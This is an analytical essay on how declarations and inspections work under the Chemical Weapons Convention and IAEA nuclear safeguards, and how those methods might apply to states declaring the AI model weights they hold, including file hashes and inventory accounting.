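# Stockpile declarations in chemical and nuclear arms control as a model for declaring AI model holdings

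## What a stockpile declaration is, and what an AI model holding would be

A stockpile declaration is a state's formal statement of the weapons, or material for weapons, that it holds, including how much and where. Most arms control agreements include one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, each member lists its stocks and the sites where it keeps them. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of their nuclear material. Inspectors then compare these lists with what they find on site.

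Several proposals for controlling advanced AI borrow from arms control treaties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews plans for an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and for an agreement on AI chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of such an agreement could also be asked which AI models they possess. Whether anyone could check their answers depends on what a declaration does in a weapons treaty and on what a member would declare when the item is a computer file.

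### What a declaration does

*Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a 2016 United Nations survey by Caughley, defines a baseline declaration as a formal statement of the current numbers, locations and technical details of whatever a treaty covers, usually due by a fixed date such as the day the treaty enters into force. Its main purpose is to give the other parties a starting point for measuring reductions. If a treaty obliges a state to destroy half its missiles, they need to know how many it had at the start. According to the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), the initial declaration set the starting inventory in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the European treaty on tanks and artillery, and in two treaties on nuclear missiles, INF and START I.

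A declaration also gives inspectors something to test. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, describe regular exchanges of data on every controlled item as the foundation of the system that negotiators built in the 1980s; inspectors check only a selection of the data. That can be enough, as an example used by the National Research Council shows. A state has 500 missiles and declares four warheads on each, but secretly puts eight on 100 of them. If inspectors open ten missiles at random, the chance that all ten carry four warheads is about 10 percent (400/500 × 399/499 and so on for ten terms). The inspection therefore exposes the false declaration roughly nine times in ten, but only because the state committed itself to the number four beforehand. For the chemical treaty, *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* treats accurate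 and timely declarations as a precondition for verification.

A declaration can also affect what a later discovery proves. If a treaty permits 20,000 tanks and someone photographs a tank in a forest, the photograph doesn't show a violation, since the tank may be one of the 20,000. Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, proposed fixing a tag to every permitted item, so that a limit on numbers becomes a ban on untagged items and a single untagged tank is evidence of a violation. They calculated how much this helps if a state adds 10 percent more tanks and paints duplicate numbers on them. Inspectors who visit two of 50 sites each week and read a tenth of the numbers there need about a year for an even chance of catching a duplicate. With tags that nobody can copy, one visit to one site has a 98 percent chance of catching the same violation. The IAEA's board applied similar logic in 1991, when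 it condemned Iraq for failing to declare some of its nuclear material.

Stockpile declarations work only if the parties have agreed on what they are counting. In 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia each informally pledged to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons, without shared definitions or a detailed exchange of data. Some Americans later accused Russia of redeploying these weapons, and Russia denied it. The National Research Council points out that such informal pledges leave no basis for confirming what each side has reported.

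### Correct and complete

Inspectors check whether a declaration is *correct*, meaning the declared items are as described, and *complete*, meaning it lists every item that must be declared.

Suppose a state declares one warehouse with 5,000 numbered artillery shells, all containing mustard agent. Inspectors count the shells, read the numbers and sample a few dozen. Everything matches, so they have good grounds to call the declaration correct. Now suppose the state also has an undeclared warehouse 200 kilometres away with 800 shells. The declaration is still correct, because every shell in the first warehouse matches its entry, but it is incomplete. Further inspection of the first warehouse might not reveal the omission.

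Mayhew and colleagues note that the two aims can call for different methods and degrees of intrusion. After South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, for example, the IAEA had access to any place at any time to establish that the country had declared everything. *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, a 2014 study by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation, takes a sober view of hidden caches. States have mostly relied on their own intelligence services to find them, sometimes with a right to make short-notice visits to suspected sites, known as challenge inspections.

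Fetter and Garwin concede that numbered tags on declared weapons cannot uncover a hidden stockpile. But the tags can stop the owner from mixing hidden weapons with declared ones, so the hidden stock needs its own storage, transport and repair, any of which might reveal it. Fetter and Garwin also note that tagging is less effective where a treaty permits some weapons of a type, because troops can train with the legal ones and keep the illegal ones hidden until shortly before a war.

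Completeness has been fairly easy to check for some items, such as missile silos, which are large and don't move. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and each relied solely on its own means, chiefly satellites, to monitor the other. According to the National Research Council, satellite photographs of silos and submarine launch tubes, displays of mobile launchers, and permanent monitoring at the factories that assembled them gave high confidence that START I declarations of deployed missiles were accurate and complete. Warheads are small and easy to conceal, which is one reason the treaties mostly counted missiles and bombers and assumed a number of warheads for each.

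How complete a declaration must be depends on how much the undeclared weapons would matter. Caughley quotes the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who reports that most people accept some undetected cheating if it is too small to matter. For example, 30 hidden tanks would change little beside 20,000 declared ones. Caughley expects a far stricter standard for eliminating nuclear weapons, because a state that kept a few warheads after all others had destroyed theirs would have an intolerable advantage.

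### Weights, and who may have them

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants consist of *weights*, very long lists of numbers that training adjusts gradually until the model's output is useful. Anyone who has the weights, suitable chips and a fairly small amount of software can run the model, but understanding its design is not enough to run it without the weights.

The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 800 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to one byte halves that, often with little loss of quality. An ordinary commercial 20-terabyte hard drive can hold 25 copies of the larger version.

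Running the model takes more equipment than storing it, because the weights have to fit into the working memory of AI chips. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 800-gigabyte file needs at least ten of them, while the halved version fits on a single server with eight. Small models can run on a laptop, but serving millions of users takes vastly more equipment. Training a large model also takes far more than running one copy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take large-scale use of AI chips to mean thousands of chips working for several months, and they think states could oversee use on that scale. One copy of a finished model is a much smaller thing for a state to hide than the training that produced it.

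A *model holding* is the set of models whose weights a state or company possesses, with every copy of them. Using a model is different from holding it: most customers send their text to a distant server, get an answer back and never receive the weights. Even so, quite a few parties may have copies:

- The developer has the master file, backups, snapshots saved during training, compressed versions for cheaper use, and variants with extra training for particular jobs.
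- Cloud companies that run the model on the developer's behalf have copies in their data centres, possibly in several countries.
- Some customers pay to run a model on their own machines, usually because their data may not leave the building.
- Governments may keep copies on closed military or intelligence networks, or for testing.
- Thieves may have one. A stolen shell leaves a gap on the shelf, whereas a stolen file is still there after the theft, so the victim may honestly declare the wrong number of holders.
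- For an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for download, the holder may be anyone at all. A declaration could record that the model is public and little else.

A treaty would have to specify which of these parties must declare. A state could declare on behalf of the companies on its territory, as states do for chemical plants, but the treaty would then have to specify which state declares an American company's weights on a server in Ireland.

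### What a model declaration might contain

The National Research Council set out four levels of detail for warhead declarations. The simplest declaration gives a total. The second breaks the total down by type and status, and the third adds the number at each facility. The most detailed lists each weapon's serial number, type, status and location. Totals are the easiest to give and also the easiest to falsify, because an invented total has to agree with very little other information.

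A company that declared "we hold 60 models" would be at the bottom of that scale. A declaration that inspectors could work with would need entries more like these:

| Entry | What the holder would state | Nearest entry for a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Which model it is, and which model it derives from | Weapon type |
| Size | Number of weights and bytes per weight | Technical details |
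| Training compute | Total arithmetic operations used in training, with dates and data centre | Production record |
| Status | In public use, internal only, or retired | Deployed, in reserve, or awaiting dismantling |
| Storage sites | Each data centre with a copy, and its owner | Facilities and bunkers |
| Number of copies | Copies at each site, backups included | Number at each facility |
| Identifying code | A short code computed from the file | Serial number |

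Definitions would be disputed from the start. For warheads, the National Research Council expected disputes over test devices and partly assembled weapons. For AI models, someone would have to decide whether a snapshot from halfway through training counts, and whether an extra day of training makes a new model or a new version of the old one.

The training compute entry is the closest thing to a production record, which inspectors can use to check whether everything made is accounted for. For now, these figures rest on the developer's word. Ansari found no independent technical check in the European Union, the United States or Britain on whether reported compute was accurate or whether developers had disclosed all the relevant training runs.

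The identifying code is the most promising entry. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and changing a single weight produces a different code. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The National Research Council proposed using such codes for warhead declarations. A state would prepare a record for each weapon, add random characters so that nobody could guess the contents, and hand over only the codes. Later the other side would pick a code, ask for the record behind it, check that the record produces the same code, and inspect the weapon. SHA-1, the algorithm the Council had in mind, is no longer secure, but its successors serve the same purpose. For models, handing over only codes would also avoid giving thieves an open list of storage sites.

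*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further and describes a sealed area inside a chip that would compute the code while the model runs. Inspectors could then confirm that the model a developer trained, the one that testers evaluated and the one in public use are the same file. The paper estimates that the technique will be ready in one to four years. It would be a strong check on correctness, but the code would work poorly as a serial number because every exact copy of a file has the same code.

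No state is known to have declared its AI model holdings under a treaty. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that international proposals for controlling AI through its chips were still concepts or in early negotiation, and that most of the verification technology they would need did not yet exist in usable form.

Much of that work focuses on computing hardware rather than on the models. Ansari gives the usual reasons: training runs need large sites and a great deal of power, suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and computing operations can be counted. None of this holds to the same degree for a trained model. Baker and colleagues likewise apply the tests of correctness and completeness to computation, splitting verification into showing that the declared uses of chips follow the rules and showing that there are no undeclared uses. Treaty drafters made a similar choice when they counted missiles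 because they could not count warheads. Focusing on hardware leaves open whether a state could credibly declare the models themselves. Shells and silos take up room, come out of factories that others can watch, and each exist as a single object. Which of those features made their declarations checkable, and does a file of model weights have any of them?

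## How the Chemical Weapons Convention handles declaration, destruction and suspected sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare their chemical weapons stocks and then destroy everything they declared while inspectors watch. A separate procedure covers places that a state may have left off its declaration.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the system. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, includes the inspectors and works under a Director-General. An Executive Council of 41 member states supervises the Secretariat between the yearly conferences of all members. The rules are in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, whose Verification Annex is almost 100 pages long, about twice the length of the treaty's articles. Modern Diplomacy's *Celebrating a milestone* (2017), a reprint of an article by the Swedish institute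 SIPRI, traces the procedures for declaring and destroying weapons partly to two US-Soviet agreements from 1989 and 1990.

### A list within 30 days

A new member must submit its declaration within 30 days of the Convention taking effect for it. Under the OPCW's *Article III*, it must state whether it owns or possesses any chemical weapons, and whether there are any in a place under its jurisdiction or control. It must therefore declare an ally's weapons on its soil.

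A state that declares that it has chemical weapons must give the name and coordinates of each storage site, with a diagram showing the boundary and every bunker. For each chemical, it gives the scientific name, the structural formula and the total weight at the site. It lists filled munitions by type, calibre, number and nominal weight of filling, and it also lists empty munitions. For chemicals stored in bulk, it gives the purity if known. Many of these entries must agree with each other. For example, a state that lists 5,000 shells at a site, each containing three kilograms of mustard agent, must include those 15 tonnes in the site's total for mustard agent.

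The Convention has a special rule for binary weapons, which keep two less toxic chemicals apart and combine them into a poison only when someone uses the weapon. The owner must declare the weight of poison that the key ingredient would yield if all of it reacted. Otherwise, an owner could report the ingredients and no poison. One ingredient of the nerve agent sarin has a molecular weight of about 100, compared with 140 for sarin, and each molecule yields one molecule of sarin. An owner with ten tonnes of that ingredient must therefore declare 14 tonnes of sarin, even if a real weapon would produce less.

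The declaration also covers activity since 1 January 1946. A state must report any chemical weapons it has sent or received since then, if the amount exceeded one tonne of a chemical in a year. It must name the other country, the dates and, as far as it can, where the weapons are now. For the years before 1970, it may give whatever records survive and explain the gaps. The state must also list every plant that has made chemical weapons or filled munitions since 1946, including plants it has already demolished. For each plant, it must give the owners, the tonnes of each chemical made and the yearly capacity. It must also list laboratories and test sites built mainly to develop chemical weapons.

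Having to declare past production and transfers makes it harder for a state to understate its stock. Suppose a plant made 900 tonnes of mustard agent and the state shipped 200 tonnes abroad. If the state declares a stock of 500 tonnes, it still has to explain the other 200 tonnes, perhaps through wartime use or earlier destruction. The country that received the shipment also has to declare it, if it is a member. The OPCW routinely passes declarations on to the other members, so each can compare the figures with its own intelligence.

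A state may legally omit from its declaration weapons buried on its territory before 1977 that are still in the ground, and weapons dumped at sea before 1985. The Convention also allows for honest mistakes by requiring a state that discovers weapons after its first declaration to report, secure and destroy them. This is sensible, since armies do lose track of old shells, but it also gives a state with a hidden store an excuse if someone finds it.

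All these entries are based on the assumption that a stock has a quantity that one person can weigh or count and another can confirm, and that a tonne shipped abroad is no longer held at home.

### The first inspection

By the day it submits its declaration, a state must secure its storage sites and stop removing weapons from them, except for destruction. It may continue ordinary maintenance, but it may not replace the chemical filling or the shell bodies. The stock that inspectors find should therefore match the declaration. Inspectors make their first visit promptly after the declaration, with at least 72 hours' notice.

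At the site, the hosts tell the inspectors how many buildings there are and how many items of each type are in each building. The inspectors can count everything, only the items in buildings they choose, or only the types of weapon they choose. They have unimpeded access to all parts of the site and pick the items themselves, so the hosts can't steer them towards a well-kept bunker. To check what is inside shells or containers, the inspectors mark them for sampling and attach a tag to each one that shows any attempt to remove or alter the tag. The sampling can happen later but must be done before destruction ends.

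Inspectors attach seals as they count the stock, to show whether anyone has removed items from a place they have already counted. They take the seals off when the count is over, unless both sides agree to keep them. The Secretariat then monitors the stock with instruments and repeat visits until the site is empty, under an agreement written for that site, to make sure that no weapons leave undetected. It chooses sites for these visits so that the hosts cannot predict the date, and normally gives 48 hours' notice. If an instrument records something unusual, the Secretariat must find out at once whether the equipment failed or something happened at the site, if necessary by sending inspectors.

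This kind of surveillance works only if a shell stays where inspectors counted it unless someone carries it out, and if its removal leaves a gap. Under those conditions, watching the bunker and its exits is enough to keep the original count valid.

### The factories

To prevent members from replacing the stocks they destroy, the Convention requires them to stop all activity at their chemical weapons plants immediately, except the work of closing them, and to finish closing them within 90 days. According to the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, workers close a plant by disconnecting the production equipment, blocking pipes and tanks with solid plates so that nobody can add or remove chemicals, and cutting the road and rail links for heavy transport. Inspectors first visit between 90 and 120 days after the Convention takes effect for the state,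 and confirm that production has stopped.

The state then has to destroy the plant's buildings and equipment. It has ten years for plants that made the most dangerous chemicals and five years for the others. The treaty measures progress on the first group by production capacity rather than by the number of plants, so a state can't meet its early targets by destroying only a few small plants.

A state can keep a plant standing for longer by temporarily converting it to destroy chemical weapons. In exceptional cases of compelling need, it can also ask the conference of all members for permission to keep a plant for peaceful purposes. A plant kept this way must be no easier to convert back to making weapons than any other civilian plant, and inspectors continue to visit it.

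The convention also covers ordinary chemical companies, since some chemicals have both military and civilian uses. Every member declares the relevant plants and chemicals when it joins and again each year. Inspectors have a right to visit, and the rules are stricter for the more dangerous chemicals. These visits go well beyond the old weapons factories, but they are still mostly to sites that the state itself has declared.

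### Destroying the declared stock

The Convention defines destruction as converting the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making weapons, and making the munitions permanently unusable. Each state chooses its own method but may not dump weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. The state pays for the destruction and normally for the inspectors.

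The destruction timetable depends on the category of weapon. Category 1 covers weapons based on chemicals in Schedule 1, the treaty's strictest list, which includes sarin, the nerve agent VX and mustard agent. Category 2 covers weapons based on other chemicals, and Category 3 covers empty munitions and equipment. States had five years to destroy Categories 2 and 3, in equal yearly steps.

The deadlines for destroying Category 1 weapons ran from 29 April 1997, when the Convention entered into force (Ireland, Department of Foreign Affairs, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, 2000). Owners had to destroy at least 1 percent within three years, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and everything within ten, by April 2007. For the 39,967 tonnes that Russia declared, the first three steps come to roughly 400, 8,000 and 18,000 tonnes. The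 slow start gave states time to build and test their destruction plants. The intermediate deadlines were meant to reassure each owner that it would not disarm long before the others. If a state could not finish in ten years, the members could extend its deadline to no more than 15 years, or April 2012.

Inspectors are involved long before a destruction plant starts operating. The owner hands over engineering drawings, operating manuals and a description of the process, including temperatures and flow rates. The Secretariat must complete its draft inspection plan at least 270 days before operations begin and visit the plant at least 240 days before. During the last 60 days, inspectors supervise the installation of their equipment and test it.

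Once the destruction plant is running, its owner notifies the inspectors at least four hours before each shipment leaves the storage site. The notice covers what is being shipped, in what quantity, and whether any items are tagged. The inspectors check the shipment when it arrives. They can then follow the weapons through the holding area and the destruction process, examine what comes out, and watch workers mutilate the empty metal casings. At the end of each active phase, they also check the remaining stock. A shell that disappeared between storage and destruction would leave a mismatch between the departure notice, the arrival count and the destruction record.

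The two largest owners, Russia and the United States, both missed the 15-year limit for destroying their stockpiles. OPCW (2017) announced on 27 September 2017, more than five years after the limit, that Russia had destroyed the last of its stock, using seven plants in all. Russia had been working to a later OPCW deadline, and The Moscow Times (2017) reported that it was a year ahead of that date. The United States destroyed its last munition, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, more than 11 years after the limit. It was also ahead of a revised deadline, having committed itself to finishing by 30 September 2023, according to Israel National News.

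The delays in destruction were embarrassing, but the declared totals made them easy to measure. In November 2017, as TASS reported, the Director-General told members that inspectors had verified the destruction of 67,851 of the 70,494 tonnes declared in Category 1, leaving 2,643 tonnes.

After the United States destroyed its last chemical munition, OPCW (2023) reported that all declared stockpiles, totalling 72,304.34 tonnes across all countries, had been destroyed. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) gives the same declared total for the end of August 2025. Russia's figure includes only the weight of the chemicals, without their shells, and the other countries' figures presumably do too.

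The figure is given to two decimal places but covers only what owners chose to declare. SpaceWar put the word "declared" in quotation marks in its report on the American announcement, and added that some states may still have secret reserves. The suspicion was right in at least one case, Syria, where inspectors confirmed a find of dozens of hidden munitions in May 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

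Counting a stockpile down to zero works for nerve agent because destroying a tonne leaves one tonne less in the world, with no copy of it remaining elsewhere.

### Challenge inspections

The procedures described so far begin with a site that a state has declared. Every member may also demand an inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to refuse.

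The accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must describe the possible violation, provide the information behind its suspicion, and identify the site as exactly as it can, if possible with coordinates to the nearest second of arc (about 30 metres). The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour, checks that it is in order and starts preparing an inspection team.

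The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three quarters of all its members, 31 out of 41, must vote against the inspection because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Without enough votes by the deadline, the inspection goes ahead, so any 11 members can ensure it proceeds by not voting against it. If the treaty instead required a three-quarters vote in favour, 11 members could block any inspection.

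After that, the Annex sets a series of time limits. Hour 0 is the team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport.

| Latest time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the accused state which site the team will inspect |
| Hour 0 | The team arrives and presents its mandate |
| Hour 12 | The state starts recording all vehicles that leave the site |
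| Hour 24 | The state accepts the requested boundary around the site or proposes another |
| Hour 36 | The state has brought the team to the boundary, where the team starts watching the exits |
| Hour 108 | The state gives the team access to the site |
| 84 hours after access | The team finishes, unless the state agrees to an extension |
| 72 hours after the team's return | The team submits a preliminary report |
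| 20 days after the inspection | The accused state receives a draft of the final report |
| 30 days after the inspection | The team submits the final report |

Most of the time before access is spent settling the site's boundary. If the accused state rejects the boundary drawn by the accuser, it must propose one that encloses the entire original area, and the two sides may negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours. If they still disagree, the accused state's boundary is used. The limits are tighter for declared facilities, where the team must be at the boundary within 24 hours. At an undeclared facility, a state that receives only the minimum notice and uses every extension has five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in.

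Securing the site is meant to make those five days less useful for removing evidence. The inspectors log, photograph and film traffic at the exits, and they may inspect departing vehicles, although the state can limit what they see. They can also take samples of air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the boundary. People leaving the site and their private cars are exempt from inspection. That exemption matters little if the inspectors are looking for several hundred artillery shells, because moving them would require lorries. Even if the shells had left before the team arrived, traces of the agent or its breakdown products might remain in the soil.

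### Managed access

A suspected site may contain secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, such as an aircraft design or a company's manufacturing process. The inspected state and the inspectors therefore negotiate how much the inspectors see, which is called *managed access*. The state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off its computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them and, in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site.

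A state that covers or closes off part of a site must make every reasonable effort to show that the part is unrelated to the accusation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The state may protect national security and take account of constitutional limits on searches, but it may not use either to hide a violation. Inspectors must begin with the least intrusive method that will work, and they may not collect unrelated information. They also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the organisation.

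Managed access works fairly well for chemicals because a laboratory test can be limited to a narrow question, such as whether sarin is present, without revealing anything else about the factory. It works less well when a state covers a large object or closes a whole building, and the Annex doesn't specify how much covering is too much. Instead, inspectors must report how much access and cooperation they received, so that an obstructive state can't simply point to the absence of evidence.

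The final report goes to all members. The Executive Council then considers whether the accused state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it examines whether the accuser should bear some of the cost. If it finds a violation, it can recommend that the conference of all members act. The conference can suspend a state's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures and, in grave cases, bring the matter to the United Nations Security Council.

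### Why nobody has used the procedure

No challenge inspection has taken place in the 29 years since the Convention took effect, so the procedure's ability to uncover a hidden stockpile can be judged only from its design. There are several competing explanations for why the procedure has never been used.

The most favourable explanation for the lack of challenge inspections is deterrence. A government that could face inspectors within days has less reason to build a secret store, so the right to request an inspection may have worked without anyone using it. Nobody can rule this out, but it fits poorly with members' public accusations. Britain accused Russia of repeatedly using nerve agents in the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, and no challenge inspection has followed.

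A second explanation is that requesting an inspection can harm the accuser. It has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or reveal what its satellites can see. The request openly antagonizes the accused state, which can respond with a request of its own. The Council will also examine the accuser's motives afterwards.

The accuser also risks the inspectors finding nothing. With five days' warning, a violator might clear out a small stock, and a report without evidence of weapons would embarrass the accuser and make the violator look innocent. A request makes sense only for a state that knows the exact site, trusts that the evidence will still be there when inspectors arrive, and is willing to reveal how it knows. Few governments are likely to be in that position. This seems to explain the lack of requests better than deterrence does, since it also accounts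 for states that voice suspicions but don't request an inspection.

Members also have less confrontational options. A state can ask the Executive Council to help clarify a doubtful situation and, if its doubts remain after 60 days, request a special session of the conference. Neither step requires a state to name a building and demand entry. But the longer states rely on these steps, the more dramatic the first challenge inspection would be, which gives each government another reason to let another government request it.

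Money may matter now, though it doesn't explain the early decades. Sending a team within hours requires inspectors, equipment and laboratories on standby. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that members had failed to pay about 20 million euros, a quarter of the OPCW's budget for the year, and that the Director-General had asked every division of the Secretariat to pause its operational activities from 1 December.

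## How nuclear inspectors account for declared material and warheads

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the same duties, but the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two groups. States without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, may keep their weapons and don't have to declare them.

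*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counts ten states that have made no such promise: the five recognised weapon states and another five that belong to no non-proliferation treaty. The recognised weapon states admit IAEA inspectors only under voluntary agreements. For 2024, the IAEA could report on material in those five countries only at "selected facilities". The most complete nuclear declarations therefore come from countries without nuclear weapons, and they mostly cover material for power stations and research. The United States and Russia have declared parts of their arsenals to each other under treaties that counted missiles and bombers.

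### How a state keeps its nuclear accounts

The duties of a state without nuclear weapons follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's board asked the Director General to use it as the basis for negotiating an agreement with each state. A state that signs accepts *safeguards*, the IAEA's term for its accounting and inspections, on all nuclear material in peaceful activities on its territory or under its control anywhere.

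Inspectors aim to detect in good time if a state diverts a *significant quantity* of nuclear material, roughly enough to make a bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. Both figures allow for some loss during manufacture.

The state must submit an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The IAEA uses the report to set up its own inventory for the country, and inspectors visit the places listed to check the report. Uranium in mines and ore mills stays outside the accounts. Full accounting starts when the material is pure enough to enrich or to make into fuel.

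To account for nuclear material, the IAEA divides sites into *material balance areas*. Each is a plant, or part of one, where the operator can measure everything that crosses the boundary and take stock of everything inside. The size of an area depends partly on how accurately the operator can measure there. If one step is commercially sensitive, the state can ask for a separate area around it, so that inspectors can account for the material going in and out while learning little about the process itself.

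Within each area, the operator keeps a running account of batches received, shipped, lost or discarded. A reactor uses up uranium and creates plutonium, so the account also has one entry for material lost to nuclear reactions and another for material produced by them. The state reports each month's changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of that month.

The operator also periodically measures everything in the area and draws up a complete list. According to Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), the list includes the material's type, quantity, exact location and form, such as pellets, powder or solution.

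Inspectors compare the state's reports with the operator's records, take their own measurements, collect duplicate samples and watch the operator calibrate instruments. They can also check shipments, because the sender and receiver each measure the material and any difference is recorded separately in the accounts. A state exporting more than one kilogram of plutonium normally has to notify the IAEA at least two weeks before preparing the material for shipping. Inspectors can then measure and seal the shipment.

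### The inventory difference

After each stocktaking, the state and the IAEA can compare the material that should be in an area with the material that is there:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts include anything produced in the area, and shipments include anything used up or discarded. The inventory difference is also called *material unaccounted for*. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and finds 590 at the end. Its inventory difference is 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 590 = 10 kilograms. That is more than a significant quantity, but it may be only a measurement error.

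At an ordinary power station, the difference should be zero, because the fuel comes in sealed, serial-numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. Accounting is harder at plants that handle material in bulk. A reprocessing plant, for example, dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium, first as a liquid and later as a powder. Some of the plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, and every measurement of weight, volume or concentration is slightly wrong.

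A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 percent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If that figure is the standard deviation (the typical size of the error), inspectors who accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm must ignore any shortfall below about 132 kilograms (1.645 × 80). The theft of one significant quantity, 8 kilograms, over the year would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 to about 6 percent. A thief would have to take about 263 kilograms, enough for about 33 bombs, for the chance of an alarm to reach 95 percent.

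Calculating the material balance more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect. In one month, the same plant handles about 667 kilograms, so the error is 6.7 kilograms and inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of noticing a loss of 22 kilograms. But a patient thief could take less than a kilogram a month, which is well within the error.

Monthly balances are also less useful if the errors are all in the same direction. Twelve independent monthly errors partly cancel, and add up to about 23 kilograms over the year (6.7 × √12). If an instrument always reads 1 percent high, the errors don't cancel and the yearly error is 80 kilograms again. This is why the standard agreement emphasizes calibration so heavily.

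The agreement allows for books that don't balance exactly. For each area, the IAEA must state in its technical conclusion how much material is unaccounted for over a period, and the limits of accuracy. The agreement also allows more inspection where the material is more dangerous. For a plant handling plutonium, the yearly maximum is 30 inspector-days multiplied by the square root of its stock or throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. For the 8-tonne plant, this is almost 2,700 inspector-days, or nine inspectors working full time. A reactor adds only 50 inspector-days to the country's total.

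### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Because measurement leaves such gaps, the agreement also provides for *containment and surveillance*. Containment means physical barriers, such as walls, tanks and sealed containers, that restrict how material moves. Surveillance usually means cameras. Someone who removed plutonium from the 8-tonne plant might not cause a noticeable inventory difference, but would still have to carry it through a door or pump it along a pipe.

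Seals and cameras keep an earlier count valid, as they do at chemical weapons stores, so inspectors don't have to weigh every container of plutonium powder again. This unbroken record is called *continuity of knowledge*. INFCIRC/153 limits inspections at large facilities to the intensity needed to maintain continuity of knowledge of the stock and of what enters and leaves.

If a container or barrier unexpectedly changes so that someone could have removed material without permission, the state must report it at once. If inspectors lose their record of the stock, they have to measure it again, which requires access to it. In Ukraine, conditions outside the government's control have kept inspectors from verifying some of the material the country declared. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the IAEA found no sign of a proliferation concern there but could not conclude that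 all of Ukraine's material was in peaceful use.

### A hidden stock and a perfect balance

Nuclear accounting, like a count of shells in a declared warehouse, misses material kept elsewhere. If a country keeps 50 kilograms of enriched uranium in a secret plant, that uranium does not enter the formula for any declared area, so it has no effect on whether the books balance.

The accounts would expose a secret enrichment plant only if it used material taken from a declared site. A state might avoid this by mining its own uranium, which is not subject to full accounting at that stage, and then purifying and enriching it in secret. The agreement would still require the state to declare the purified uranium, but inspectors would have no record in the accounts to start from.

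After the initial visits, the agreement also limited routine inspections to the records and agreed points within declared facilities. If the IAEA thought the available information inadequate, it could ask for a *special inspection* elsewhere, but it had to consult the state and obtain its agreement. If they disagreed and the matter was urgent, the board could call on the state to act. A special inspection was therefore an open confrontation, much like a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty.

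Baker finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although the states abandoned their weapons programmes, or others discovered the programmes, before any bomb was produced. Iraq's secret programme, which it ran while under a full safeguards agreement, did the most to change the system. According to the IAEA, that programme and later events in North Korea showed that inspectors also had to look for undeclared material and activities.

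### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA could make some of the changes under its existing agreements, but others required new legal powers. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can accept on top of its safeguards agreement.

A state with an Additional Protocol must declare much more than its nuclear material. It must describe all buildings on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make specialised equipment such as parts for enrichment centrifuges. It must also report exports of such equipment and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. A government hiding an enrichment plant would therefore have to lie about several other activities, including where the uranium came from and who built the machines. Some of those lies would conflict with what other countries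 know. For instance, if a supplier reports selling special pumps to a country that has declared no use for them, inspectors have a reason to ask questions.

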